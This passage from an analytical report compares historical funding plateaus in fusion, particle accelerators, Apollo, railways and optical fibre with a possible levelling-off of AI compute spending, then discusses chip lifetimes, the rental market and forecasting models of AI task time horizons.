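| 1974 | TFR, France | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | $190 million |
| 1978 | Alcator A, US | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | $794 million |
| 1984 | Alcator C, US | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $739 million |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | $336 million |
| 1995 | TFTR, US | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | $411 million |

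From 1969 to 1978, fusion's triple product rose 1,200-fold, or 2.2× a year. US funding peaked at $815 million in fiscal year 1977 and stayed within about 11% of that until 1984. From 1978 to 1984, the triple product grew 1.3× a year, a third of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. From 1984 to 1995, as funding fell, it grew 1.2× a year. No tokamak had beaten TFTR's record by August 2025.

A third of the earlier pace is within the 27% to 61% range in the worked example for AI. But a few record-breaking machines are too little evidence to confirm that range, and the early tokamaks started from a very low base.

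Most of the gain came from making the plasma hotter and keeping it hot for longer. TFTR's plasma was 143 times as hot as T-3's and kept its heat 93 times as long, but was only three times as dense. Larger plasmas generally keep their heat longer, and Rowberg notes that progress required bigger facilities almost from the beginning.

The triple product also overstates TFTR's performance. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but higher temperature cannot make up for a shortfall in either, and the useful temperature range is about 10 to 30 keV. TFTR set its record at 43 keV, with fusion power only 0.16 times the heating power. JET reached a ratio of 0.63 in 1997 with a lower triple product. That was still the best ratio for any tokamak as of 2025, so progress stalled in the 1990s by either measure.

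### Why fusion slowed

American fusion researchers received much less money than they had planned for. In 1979 the Department of Energy estimated that a demonstration power plant could be running by 2000 for $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars. Congress wrote that date into law in 1980 but never provided the funds. Rowberg's figures imply that the programme received about 42% of the planned sum over those two decades, after adjusting for inflation. It built no major new facilities after 1983. The department cancelled one large tokamak in the early 1990s, budget cuts ended plans for another in 1995, and Congress withdrew the United States from ITER in 1998.

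Falling demand for new energy sources explains much of the funding shortage. Congress raised the fusion budget during the oil crises of the 1970s, then lost interest as energy became less of a political issue. According to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?*, federal spending on all civilian energy technology fell by nearly 80% between 1978 and 1998. Spending on magnetic fusion fell by 70%, so Congress did not single it out for cuts.

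Slow progress probably made the cuts to fusion worse. In the early 1980s, officials told Congress that practical fusion power was still 40 to 50 years away, and Rowberg thinks the prospect of funding it for that long was a major reason for the later cuts. Congress cut the fusion budget by 34.5% in 1996, and the American Institute of Physics reported at the time that fusion lost far more than the Department of Energy's other three main physics programmes.

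American budgets do not fully explain the stall, because other countries kept spending. AIP put the US share of world fusion funding at about 15% in the late 1990s, which implies a world total of roughly $1.5 billion a year. Europe and Japan both ran large tokamaks, but neither beat TFTR's triple product. The next step required a much bigger machine, and Rowberg reports that researchers widely believed no single country would pay for it. The countries that planned ITER together took years to decide whether to build it. By 2025, ITER was projected to reach full performance in 2039, 44 years after TFTR's record.

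Designers also did not fully understand plasma. In 1982 researchers discovered that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once it receives enough heating power. They could not reliably predict how much power this would take until physicists in Lausanne published a model in 2026, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026). More money could have paid for more experiments, but nobody knows how much sooner they would have answered this question.

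Fusion research made some progress that the flat triple-product record does not show. JET's experiments in 2021 and 2023 were designed to produce long pulses and test operating methods for ITER, not to raise the triple product. They released 59 and 69 megajoules of fusion energy, each a record for a single experiment at the time.

### Ignition and private investment

The first experiment to pass breakeven was at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California. NIF, which is not a tokamak, uses lasers to compress a small fuel capsule until it fuses. Its gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, gain was about 0.03 in 2017, 0.69 in August 2021, 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025.

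That is more than a hundredfold improvement in eight years at the same facility, with at most 40% more laser energy. *The Future of Ignition* (2025), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, attributes the higher yields since 2022 to existing tools. The increase was steep partly because, above a threshold, fusion reactions heat the surrounding fuel and trigger more fusion. Below the threshold, years of better targets and laser pulses had produced much smaller gains.

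NIF's progress is weak evidence about fusion energy budgets, because the government funds the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research. NIF is also far from a power plant. The gain excludes the electricity the lasers consume, and the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) reports that a commercial plant might have to fire them ten times a second. In early 2026, NIF's director listed growing damage to its optics as a problem, and the damage had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

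Private investors have meanwhile put new money into fusion. Companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years the industry's association has tracked funding (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). The federal fusion energy programme's 2025 budget was $790 million. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, raised another $1 billion in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026).

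The company's SPARC tokamak could be the first to beat TFTR's 1995 record. Its projected density, temperature and confinement time imply a triple product of about 6.2 × 10²¹, eight times that record. In 2025 the company expected to reach this in 2027. Success would not prove that fusion had lacked only money, because SPARC depends on superconducting magnets stronger than any TFTR's designers could have bought.

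### The Livingston chart

Particle accelerators use electric fields to speed up particles and magnets to steer them. Physicists smash the particles together and study what comes out. Higher energies let them create heavier particles. The Livingston chart plots the energy of leading accelerators, on a logarithmic scale, against the year they opened.

To compare different designs, the chart uses equivalent beam energy. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward. When two protons with equal energy collide head-on, all of it is available to make new particles. The equivalent beam energy is what a single beam would need, against a stationary target, to produce the same collision:

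equivalent beam energy = (collision energy)² / (2 × proton rest energy)

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, has a design collision energy of 14 TeV, or 14 trillion electronvolts. A proton's rest energy is 0.00094 TeV, so a proton beam hitting stationary protons would need an energy of about 100,000 TeV to produce the same collision energy.

Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, found that this measure had grown about 33-fold per decade for six decades, or 1.4× a year. Because the measure squares collision energy, the energy available to make new particles grew more slowly, at about 1.2× a year. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that this exponential growth in energy brought only linear progress in what physicists could discover, because the masses of known particles are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic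 scale. Scaling laws describe a similar relationship between training compute and AI performance.

The smooth trend consisted of many shorter ones, because each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and a new type took over, according to *Big and Small* (2010). The first practical cyclotron, in 1932, was 32 centimetres across and accelerated protons to 1.22 million electronvolts (MeV). Later machines steered their beams with magnetic fields that weakened slightly towards the outside of the ring. These fields kept particles only loosely on course, so the beam needed a wide pipe and enormous magnets. In the early 1950s physicists expected the method to become impractical at around 10 billion electronvolts (GeV), according to *Collider Experiment*.

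In 1952 several physicists proposed magnets that alternately squeeze a particle beam horizontally and vertically. Each magnet also spreads the beam in the other direction, but a sequence of them keeps it narrow, so the magnets could be much smaller. Later designers collided two beams instead of firing one at a stationary target. The Tevatron, near Chicago, then introduced superconducting magnets, which carry large currents without electrical resistance and can bend faster particles around the same ring.

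These designs reached energies that money alone could not have. In 1954 the physicist Enrico Fermi extrapolated the trend to a 5,000 TeV accelerator as large as the Earth. According to *The International Linear Collider* (2007), he expected it to be possible in 1994 for $170 billion. The LHC's ring is 27 kilometres around, yet a beam hitting a stationary target would need 20 times the energy of Fermi's to match its collisions.

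Even with new designs, each leading accelerator tended to cost more than the last. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) reports that the construction cost per unit of collision energy fell 200-fold between a CERN accelerator of 1959 and the LHC, but collision energy rose by a larger factor.

### The Super Collider and the LHC

The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas was meant to be the next leading accelerator, producing 40 TeV collisions in an 87-kilometre ring. Its estimated cost changed many times and had reached $11.8 billion by 1993, when Congress cancelled it. According to AIP, Congress still gave the rest of high-energy physics between 96% and 104% of what the Department of Energy requested each year from 1991 to 1996.

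Physical limits did not stop the Super Collider, since CERN soon built a collider on similar principles, the LHC, which opened in 2008. Palmer and Gallardo had expected the LHC by 2005, which would have put it almost exactly on the Livingston trend, so the trend continued after the American cancellation with a delay of about three years. The Super Collider would have had about eight times the LHC's equivalent beam energy, or six years of growth at the historical rate.

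The LHC was affordable partly because CERN already had a tunnel and smaller accelerators to feed it. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, fitted a formula to 17 projects that shows how much this saved. For a collider with superconducting magnets, the cost in billions of 2014 dollars is roughly

cost = 2√(L/10) + 2√E + 2√(P/100)

where L is the length of the tunnels in kilometres, E is the collision energy in TeV and P is the electric power in megawatts. For the LHC, with 27 kilometres, 14 TeV and about 40 megawatts, building everything from nothing would cost about $12 billion. The formula is accurate only to within about 30%.

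Shiltsev estimated that the world could afford about $10 billion for a new collider, by setting aside a third of the field's $3 billion annual worldwide budget for a decade. A proposed 100 TeV machine with a 100-kilometre tunnel would cost about $30 billion. No collider has exceeded the LHC's energy since it opened. If the old trend had continued, colliders would have reached more than 300 TeV by 2026.

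Both money and technology limit the next step. In the formula, cost grows with the square root of size, so continuing the old trend with existing technology would require spending on each new machine to grow about 9% a year. That is much slower than the growth in AI spending, but a field with a flat budget can't afford it. A cheaper design could restart growth, as in 1952. Physicists have proposed colliding muons, heavier relatives of electrons, or accelerating particles with waves in a plasma. Shiltsev notes that a muon collider still needs much research, partly because muons are unstable.

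Other designs are limited by physics. Electrons on a curved path lose energy as radiation, and the loss rises steeply with their energy. In the LHC's tunnel, a 250 GeV electron would lose 80 GeV on every lap. More electricity could replace some of the lost energy, but at higher energies the only practical options are a much larger ring or a straight accelerator.

A collider's usefulness depends on the number of collisions as well as their energy, because more collisions help physicists detect rare events. By 2018 the LHC was delivering more potential collisions each year than all earlier colliders of its type had in their entire histories.

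### Apollo and launch costs

NASA's budget, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $5 billion in 1958 to more than $67 billion in 1964 and 1965, according to Seibert (2025). Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA’s Budget Is Huge (When It’s Really Tiny)* reports that NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. By the first Moon landing in 1969, the budget had fallen to about $41 billion. Apollo could still reach its goal four years after its funding peaked because the government had already paid for most of the development.

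Astronauts landed on the Moon five more times, most recently in December 1972. After that, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for more than 50 years. Human spaceflight went backwards in how far people could go, and neither fusion nor particle accelerators regressed nearly as much.

The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, attributes the cuts to Apollo to a loss of political support once the United States had won the race against the Soviet Union. Physical limits cannot have been the reason, since NASA had just landed people on the Moon six times. NASA had hoped to build a permanent space station and lunar bases, and to send a mission to Mars. The government approved only a scaled-down Space Shuttle, according to a history on the wiki host Fandom.

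NASA's budget has been fairly steady since the 1970s after adjusting for inflation, though its share of federal spending fell to 0.35% by 2025. About half of the budget pays for human spaceflight. For decades, NASA used that money to fly crews in low Earth orbit and sent no one farther.

It also didn't make launches cheap. The Shuttle was partly reusable, but a flight cost about $1.5 billion and carried at most about 27 tonnes, or roughly $55,000 per kilogram. SpaceX's Falcon 9, whose first stage can land and fly again, brought the advertised price below $3,000 per kilogram by 2018. Low demand may be the main reason prices stayed high for decades. Expensive launches attracted few customers, and with few flights a year there was little to gain from making rockets quick to reuse. A lack of money is a poor explanation, because NASA's budget was much larger than SpaceX's.

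Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, gives a rough idea of how much cheaper it has become to land people on the Moon. Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, while Artemis is on course to cost about $105 billion (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). The two programmes have different spacecraft and aims, so better technology explains only part of the gap.

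### Separating money from physics

It is hard to tell from dates alone whether a field slowed because it lacked money or because its problem got harder, since each affects the other. A harder next step is also more expensive, so governments are more likely to refuse to fund it. *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) suggests that, above some acceptable price, the chance of approval falls with the square or cube of the cost, so doubling the price would cut the chance to a quarter or an eighth of what it was. That rule comes from house prices and is only an illustration, but the cancelled tokamaks and the Super Collider fit the general pattern.

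Success also attracts money. Between 1969 and 1973, American fusion funding rose only 10% after inflation, yet the triple product more than doubled each year because laboratories outside the Soviet Union had begun to copy the Soviet tokamak. Congress raised the budget sharply only after those results and the 1973 oil crisis. The new design therefore came before most of the money, although funding and performance both rose in the 1970s.

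The clearest evidence comes from cases where one factor changed and the others stayed much the same. Congress and CERN faced the same physics in 1993, but only CERN went on to build its collider, so the American decision was about money and priorities. The Moon was no harder to reach in 1973 than in 1972, so Apollo ended for lack of demand. Tokamaks after 1995 offer no such comparison because no country paid for a much larger machine. The best explanation is that physics determined how large the next step had to be, and governments decided not to pay for it.

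After funding stopped growing, progress lasted much longer in fields whose machines took longer to build. TFTR set its record 18 years after US fusion funding peaked, and the LHC opened 15 years after Congress cancelled the Super Collider. Apollo's first landing came four years after its budget stopped growing. *Ultimate Colliders* reports that large accelerators take 5 to 11 years to build, and that construction time grows with the square root of cost.

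Given Epoch AI's estimates of construction times, AI projects already under way when spending levelled off would add computing capacity for a few years, rather than 15. Developers could then keep improving their methods on the same hardware, as researchers did at NIF, but there is no reason to expect a threshold like ignition that would make their gains as large.

### What the choice of cases hides

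Fusion, accelerators and Apollo are famous for slowing down, so they are bound to make the effects of flat funding look worse than they usually are. People rarely discuss technologies that kept improving after their budgets levelled off, such as supercomputers, whose performance grew about 1.4× a year on fairly stable budgets. A fair estimate of the effects of flat funding would require choosing technologies by their funding history, regardless of what happened next.

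All three also depended on single, very large projects. A government either completes a collider's tunnel or abandons it, so half the money does not buy a collider with half the energy. With a smaller budget, AI developers can do smaller training runs and still learn something from each. They also buy chips that improve through Moore's law, whereas fusion researchers and accelerator physicists had to develop much of their own equipment.

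Funding in these cases mostly fell instead of levelling off. The American fusion budget fell 71% between 1977 and 1999, and NASA's fell about 39% between 1965 and 1969. The flat American fusion budget from 1977 to 1984 is the closest match to a plateau in AI spending, but it was only one country's contribution to a worldwide effort.

Finally, taxpayers funded all three, and none could fund its next machine by selling what the last one produced. AI companies have customers, so revenue from a useful but expensive model can fund its successor. They also depend on investors, who can withdraw their money faster than a government can cancel a programme, as the builders of railways and optical-fibre networks found.

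## Railways and optical fibre after their investment booms

Private investors paid for Britain's railways in the 1840s and for America's long-distance fibre networks in the late 1990s. In both cases, spending collapsed soon after its peak, but traffic kept growing for years.

### The railway boom of the 1840s

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compiles annual figures for the British economy and its railways. Railway investment rose from 1% of GDP in 1844 to 7.3% in 1847. The 1847 share was about four times Goldman Sachs' estimate of AI's share of the US economy in 2026. By 1852, annual railway investment had fallen 78%.

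| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 1.2% | 8,707 | 22.0 | 2,527 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 1.4% | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

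Railway share prices peaked two years before investment did. According to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), they fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line during the boom, but that companies had built only about half of that by the early 1850s.

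The new lines cost more and earned less than promoters had promised. Promoters typically said that a mile would cost £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year before operating expenses, or 10% of its cost. The actual cost was 50–100% higher and the revenue was mostly £1,000–1,500, so a new line brought in 2.5–5% of its cost each year.

### Rail traffic after the crash

Railway revenue tripled between 1847 and 1860. Some of the increase came from lines that opened after the investment peak, but the existing track also became busier. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848, as companies opened lines faster than passenger and freight traffic grew. It did not return to its 1845 level until 1856.

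Traffic continued to grow for the rest of the century. According to Ville's *Transport* (2004), track length tripled between 1850 and 1900, while passenger numbers rose 15-fold and the weight of freight 11-fold. Each kilometre of track therefore carried about five times as many passengers as in 1850. Trains also became faster. *Time is Money* (2006) estimates that by 1912 the time they saved, compared with coaches or walking, was worth more than 10% of national income.

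However, these long-run figures include the results of another boom. Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022) describes how investors put about £170 million into railways, mostly within four years, and extended the network from about 10,000 miles to 15,000. Investors had put in roughly as much in the 1840s, when the economy was smaller.

The 1850s are a better test, because investment stayed between £9 million and £13 million a year. Passenger numbers grew 7.7% a year over the decade, compared with 14.5% between 1842 and 1850. On a logarithmic scale, that is 55% of the earlier growth rate. But companies were still investing about twice as much each year as they had just before the boom.

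### Optical fibre

Capital spending by US telecommunications companies peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026). *Communications of the ACM* reports that there were more than 60 bankruptcies by 2002 and that companies laid comparatively little fibre for most of the following decade.

Many companies had built for internet traffic that would double every three or four months, but it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic grows 512-fold if it doubles every four months and eightfold if it doubles every year.

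Much of the network was therefore idle when the money ran out. In 2001 Deseret News reported that 95% of fibre lines were unused. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an analyst's estimate that the fibres in use were using only 10% of their available wavelengths, which are different colours of light that can each carry a separate stream of data. If both figures were right, the installed fibre could in principle carry 200 times as much data as it did. Laser Focus World is cautious about such numbers, partly because carriers deliberately leave room for growth.

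Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light down the same strand of fibre. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* describes how this technology matured during the internet's rapid growth in the 1990s. A strand that carries 80 colours at 10 gigabits per second each has a capacity of 800 gigabits per second, while average traffic on all American internet backbones at the end of 2002 was around 300 gigabits per second. To add colours, a company has to buy new equipment for the line, but it does not have to dig up the ground again.

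Prices fell steeply, which hurt the owners and helped their customers. For example, Deseret News reports that the price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

Much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any traffic because better fibre came onto the market, according to a contributor to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers. Even durable assets can become obsolete, although existing fibre still had enough capacity for traffic to keep growing with little new construction.

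In both booms, building the network cost much more than running it. An owner who had overpaid could therefore still earn more by operating the network than by shutting it down, as could a company that bought it cheaply from a bankrupt owner. Customers then took years to find uses for the extra capacity, and operators became more efficient. Ville reports that railway productivity grew 2.2% a year between 1830 and 1860, faster than that of roads, canals or shipping.

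Owners of AI data centres would have the same reason to keep their chips running after a crash. Better algorithms could get more from each chip, much as adding wavelengths let each fibre carry more data. But track and fibre can last for decades, while companies expect to replace AI chips within a few years.

### How far the stock of chips would grow

Suppose that spending on AI chips has doubled every year and that each chip lasts five years. If companies spend $100 billion this year, they spent $50 billion last year, and $25 billion, $12.5 billion and $6.25 billion in the three years before that. The chips in service cost about $194 billion in total, or about 1.9 times this year's spending.

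If spending then stays at $100 billion a year, the stock keeps growing because each year's purchases exceed the chips being retired. After four years, every chip in service comes from a $100 billion year, and the stock has grown a further 2.6-fold, to five years' worth of spending. From then on, new purchases only replace old chips.

But each replacement chip is better than the one it replaces. The next table is based on the assumption that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before. It also shows what happens if spending drops by 80% after the peak or stops altogether.

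| Years after the peak | Cost of chips in service if spending stays flat (years of peak spending) | Computing capacity if spending stays flat | Capacity if spending falls 80% | Capacity if spending stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.9× | 1.2× | 0.99× |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.1× | 1.4× | 0.96× |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.8× | 1.7× | 0.88× |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.1× | 1.9× | 0.65× |
| 5 | 5.0 | 9.9× | 2.0× | 0 |

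With flat spending, computing capacity grows almost tenfold in five years. Better chips multiply it by 5.4, and the fleet's growth to its mature size adds a one-time factor of 1.8. The one-time factor is smaller than 2.6 because the extra chips in a mature fleet are older and provide less computing per dollar. It equals only about seven months of growth at the pace before the plateau, when capacity was rising 2.8-fold a year.

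For the same reason, the result depends little on how long chips last. The one-time factor would be 1.5 if they lasted three years and 2.1 if they lasted eight. Their lifetime matters much more if companies stop buying. British railways in 1860 still ran on track from the 1840s, but a fleet of five-year chips would lose a third of its capacity in four years and the rest in the fifth. The actual decline would be more gradual, because not every chip would last exactly five years.

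An 80% cut is less damaging here than in the earlier worked example, where effective compute fell 16% in the following year. That example assumed developers bought all their computation at the cost of new chips. With a large stock of existing chips, owners would lower rents to keep them in use, so developers could rent more computation with a smaller budget. Capacity would continue to rise for four years, then almost stall when the large batch of chips from the peak year retired.

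Data centre buildings and power equipment, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates make up about a third of the cost of a campus, last longer than chips. Once the stock of chips stopped growing, a company could in principle reuse them, spend its whole budget on chips and buy about 1.5 times as many. However, old buildings may not be able to power and cool new generations of chips. Racks of conventional processors typically drew 5–10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can draw well over 100 and increasingly need liquid cooling.

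### How long AI chips last

The lifetime that companies assume for AI chips in their accounts is disputed. Companies spread a chip's cost over its expected life, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits. Fortune (2025) reports the investor Michael Burry's estimate that large technology companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon cut its assumption from six years to five, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet still used six in June 2026, according to Li's Chinese-language report *Is the AI spending boom planting a "depreciation time bomb"?*. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not convinced that these estimates of chip life are unreasonable.

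The chips themselves seem durable. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud service retired Nvidia's P100 nine years after its launch and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, neither because the chips had stopped working. These ages are measured from each model's launch, so many individual chips were in use for less time. Zeoli also cites replacement rates of 0.36% a year for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82% for the H100 at an American supercomputing centre, although these are based on only six replacements. An often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year is based on interruptions to a training run at Meta, and most of the underlying memory errors require only a restart.

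A chip can become obsolete while it still works. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, and argues that AI chips have a useful life at most half as long as companies assume. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* says a chip is due for retirement when its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output.

The A100, released in 2020, still rented for well above its running cost in 2026. By Zeoli's figures, its rent had fallen from $4.10 an hour to between $1.02 and $1.58, while running it cost about $0.40. Rents would have to fall another 61–75% before owners lost money by leaving it on. This is good evidence against a three-year life, though demand for AI chips was unusually strong during most of that period.

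Where electricity is scarce, an old chip uses power that would let a new one do more work. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, therefore distinguishes between what a chip earns and what it would cost to replace its capability. After spending plateaus, fewer new chips would compete for power and space, so owners would probably keep old ones for longer, as supercomputer owners did after 2013.

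A plateau would also make AI companies look less profitable. Companies usually record the same depreciation expense for a chip each year, but the chip earns most of its money early. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of a fleet's net cash when the number of installed chips grows 50% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. Profit margins would therefore shrink even if every chip kept working, and investors might respond by cutting spending further.

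### Whether computing capacity is underused

AI computing capacity was scarce in September 2026. Jeong's Korean-language report *AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's older H100 scarce* (2026) found that the hourly price of renting an H100 had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28, as companies that could not get newer chips turned to older ones.

By late November, the rental market for Nvidia chips had loosened. SpaceX had cut rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips by up to 35%, and Anthropic reportedly would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200 chips, according to Liberty Times' Chinese-language report *SpaceX reportedly slashes Nvidia Blackwell rents* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups had rented more than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are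 Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

These reports do not show that demand for AI had fallen. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) suggests that American restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may have freed capacity for others at the same time as a lot of other computing capacity came up for rent. A company that returns older chips may also be replacing them with newer ones.

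Many chips outside the leading AI companies seem to be idle. In a survey by VentureBeat, 79% of respondents from organisations with at least 100 employees said their AI chips were idle at least half the time. Jiqizhixin's Chinese-language report *79% of companies use less than half of their GPU capacity* (2026) explains that many companies bought chips during the shortage, but their staff preferred models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't run on those chips. Companies may also be deliberately keeping some capacity in reserve for busy periods.

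The survey had only 385 respondents and provides little information about the cloud companies' much larger fleets. Zeoli cites Alphabet's statements that its seven- and eight-year-old chips are fully utilised, and a similar statement from Nvidia about the A100, although both companies benefit from the belief that chips last. Even if every AI chip were idle half the time, using them fully would only double the available computation, equivalent to about two years of progress in price-performance at 1.4× a year. A network with room for 200 times its current traffic, as the 2001 estimates for fibre imply, could absorb traffic doubling every year for more than seven years.

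## Models of a compute slowdown

Three models estimate how AI would progress if computing power grew more slowly. They differ mainly in how they treat algorithms. *Slowdown After 2028*, by Vladimir Nesov, projects only raw compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve only as fast as growth in experiment compute allows. The AI Futures Model also includes the work of human and AI researchers.

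### Nesov's projection of raw compute

Nesov compares the computing systems behind successive frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Systems from 2024 had about 100,000 H100 chips and a peak of 10²⁰. He expected a site in Abilene, Texas, to give OpenAI about 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026, roughly 160 times the speed of GPT-4's system, or growth of 3.55× a year.

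The cost of the leading training system was rising 2.35× a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, it would reach about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible, but that nobody would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once funding stops rising, training systems grow only as fast as price-performance improves, at 1.4× a year.

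From 2022 to 2028, systems grow 3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000-fold. At 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes

ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

so it would finish around 2050. Nesov also expected the second increase to improve pretraining less than the first, because developers would have run out of new text. By his estimate, the best use of a 2028 system would require 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion read 14 times.

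The projection makes no assumption about how fast algorithms improve. It describes a world in which reinforcement learning stops producing gains and nothing else transforms the field before the 2040s. Nesov did not particularly expect that world, but he could not rule it out.

Some readers questioned the 1.4× because they expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make systems cheaper. Removing all the profit would save less than three of the 22 years (see the discussion of chip prices). Nesov added that cheaper chips would also sharpen the contrast between the two periods, because companies would still spend all the money they could raise. They would build even larger systems before 2029 and have less room to grow afterwards.

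Another reader used the supply of chips instead of budgets to estimate that compute would grow about 1.56× a year. Nesov reached almost the same figure from the history of the dot-com boom. The largest projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year, or three to four times as much. If AI companies follow the same path and put two years' budget into each system, a 2050 system would cost $840 billion, six times as much as the one in 2028. Spending would then grow about 1.1× a year and compute about 1.55×, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. Nesov predicted a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

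A third reader thought 1.4× was too high, because flat spending on chips should also slow chip research. Nesov replied that advances in chip making take many years to arrive, so research funded by the boom could keep the trend going through the 2030s. At the declining rate calculated earlier from Bloom and colleagues' figures, a 2,000-fold increase would take about 51 years.

### Why task length grows in proportion to compute

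Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends only on its effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. With all growth rates in logarithms, the time horizon then grows at

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

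Under the idea-production law, efficiency growth settles at g_A = (λ/β) × g_E, where g_E is the growth rate of experiment compute. If a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, g. Substituting gives

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The last step uses the historical record from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled about every seven months and research compute also seems to have grown at a steady rate. If g_Y and g were both constant, γ must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, in which multiplying effective compute by ten always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

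OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate over this period. With λ/β at 0.95, this implies that γ is about 0.5, so completing tasks ten times as long takes roughly 100 times as much effective compute.

### A test on two model families

The researchers tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. If the power law holds, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope in both families.

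They fitted a single slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level, the slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little for their size. The researchers therefore used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss with a better balance of size and text. With those figures, the slope explained 94.9% of the remaining variation.

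This test provides only modest support because it covers just two model families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and METR's direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than usual. It also tests only the link from effective compute to time horizons, not the more doubtful assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a problem with the power law itself. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the historical growth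 came from this easier range, so a slope fitted to the whole period may be too steep for longer tasks.

### Why later milestones slip more

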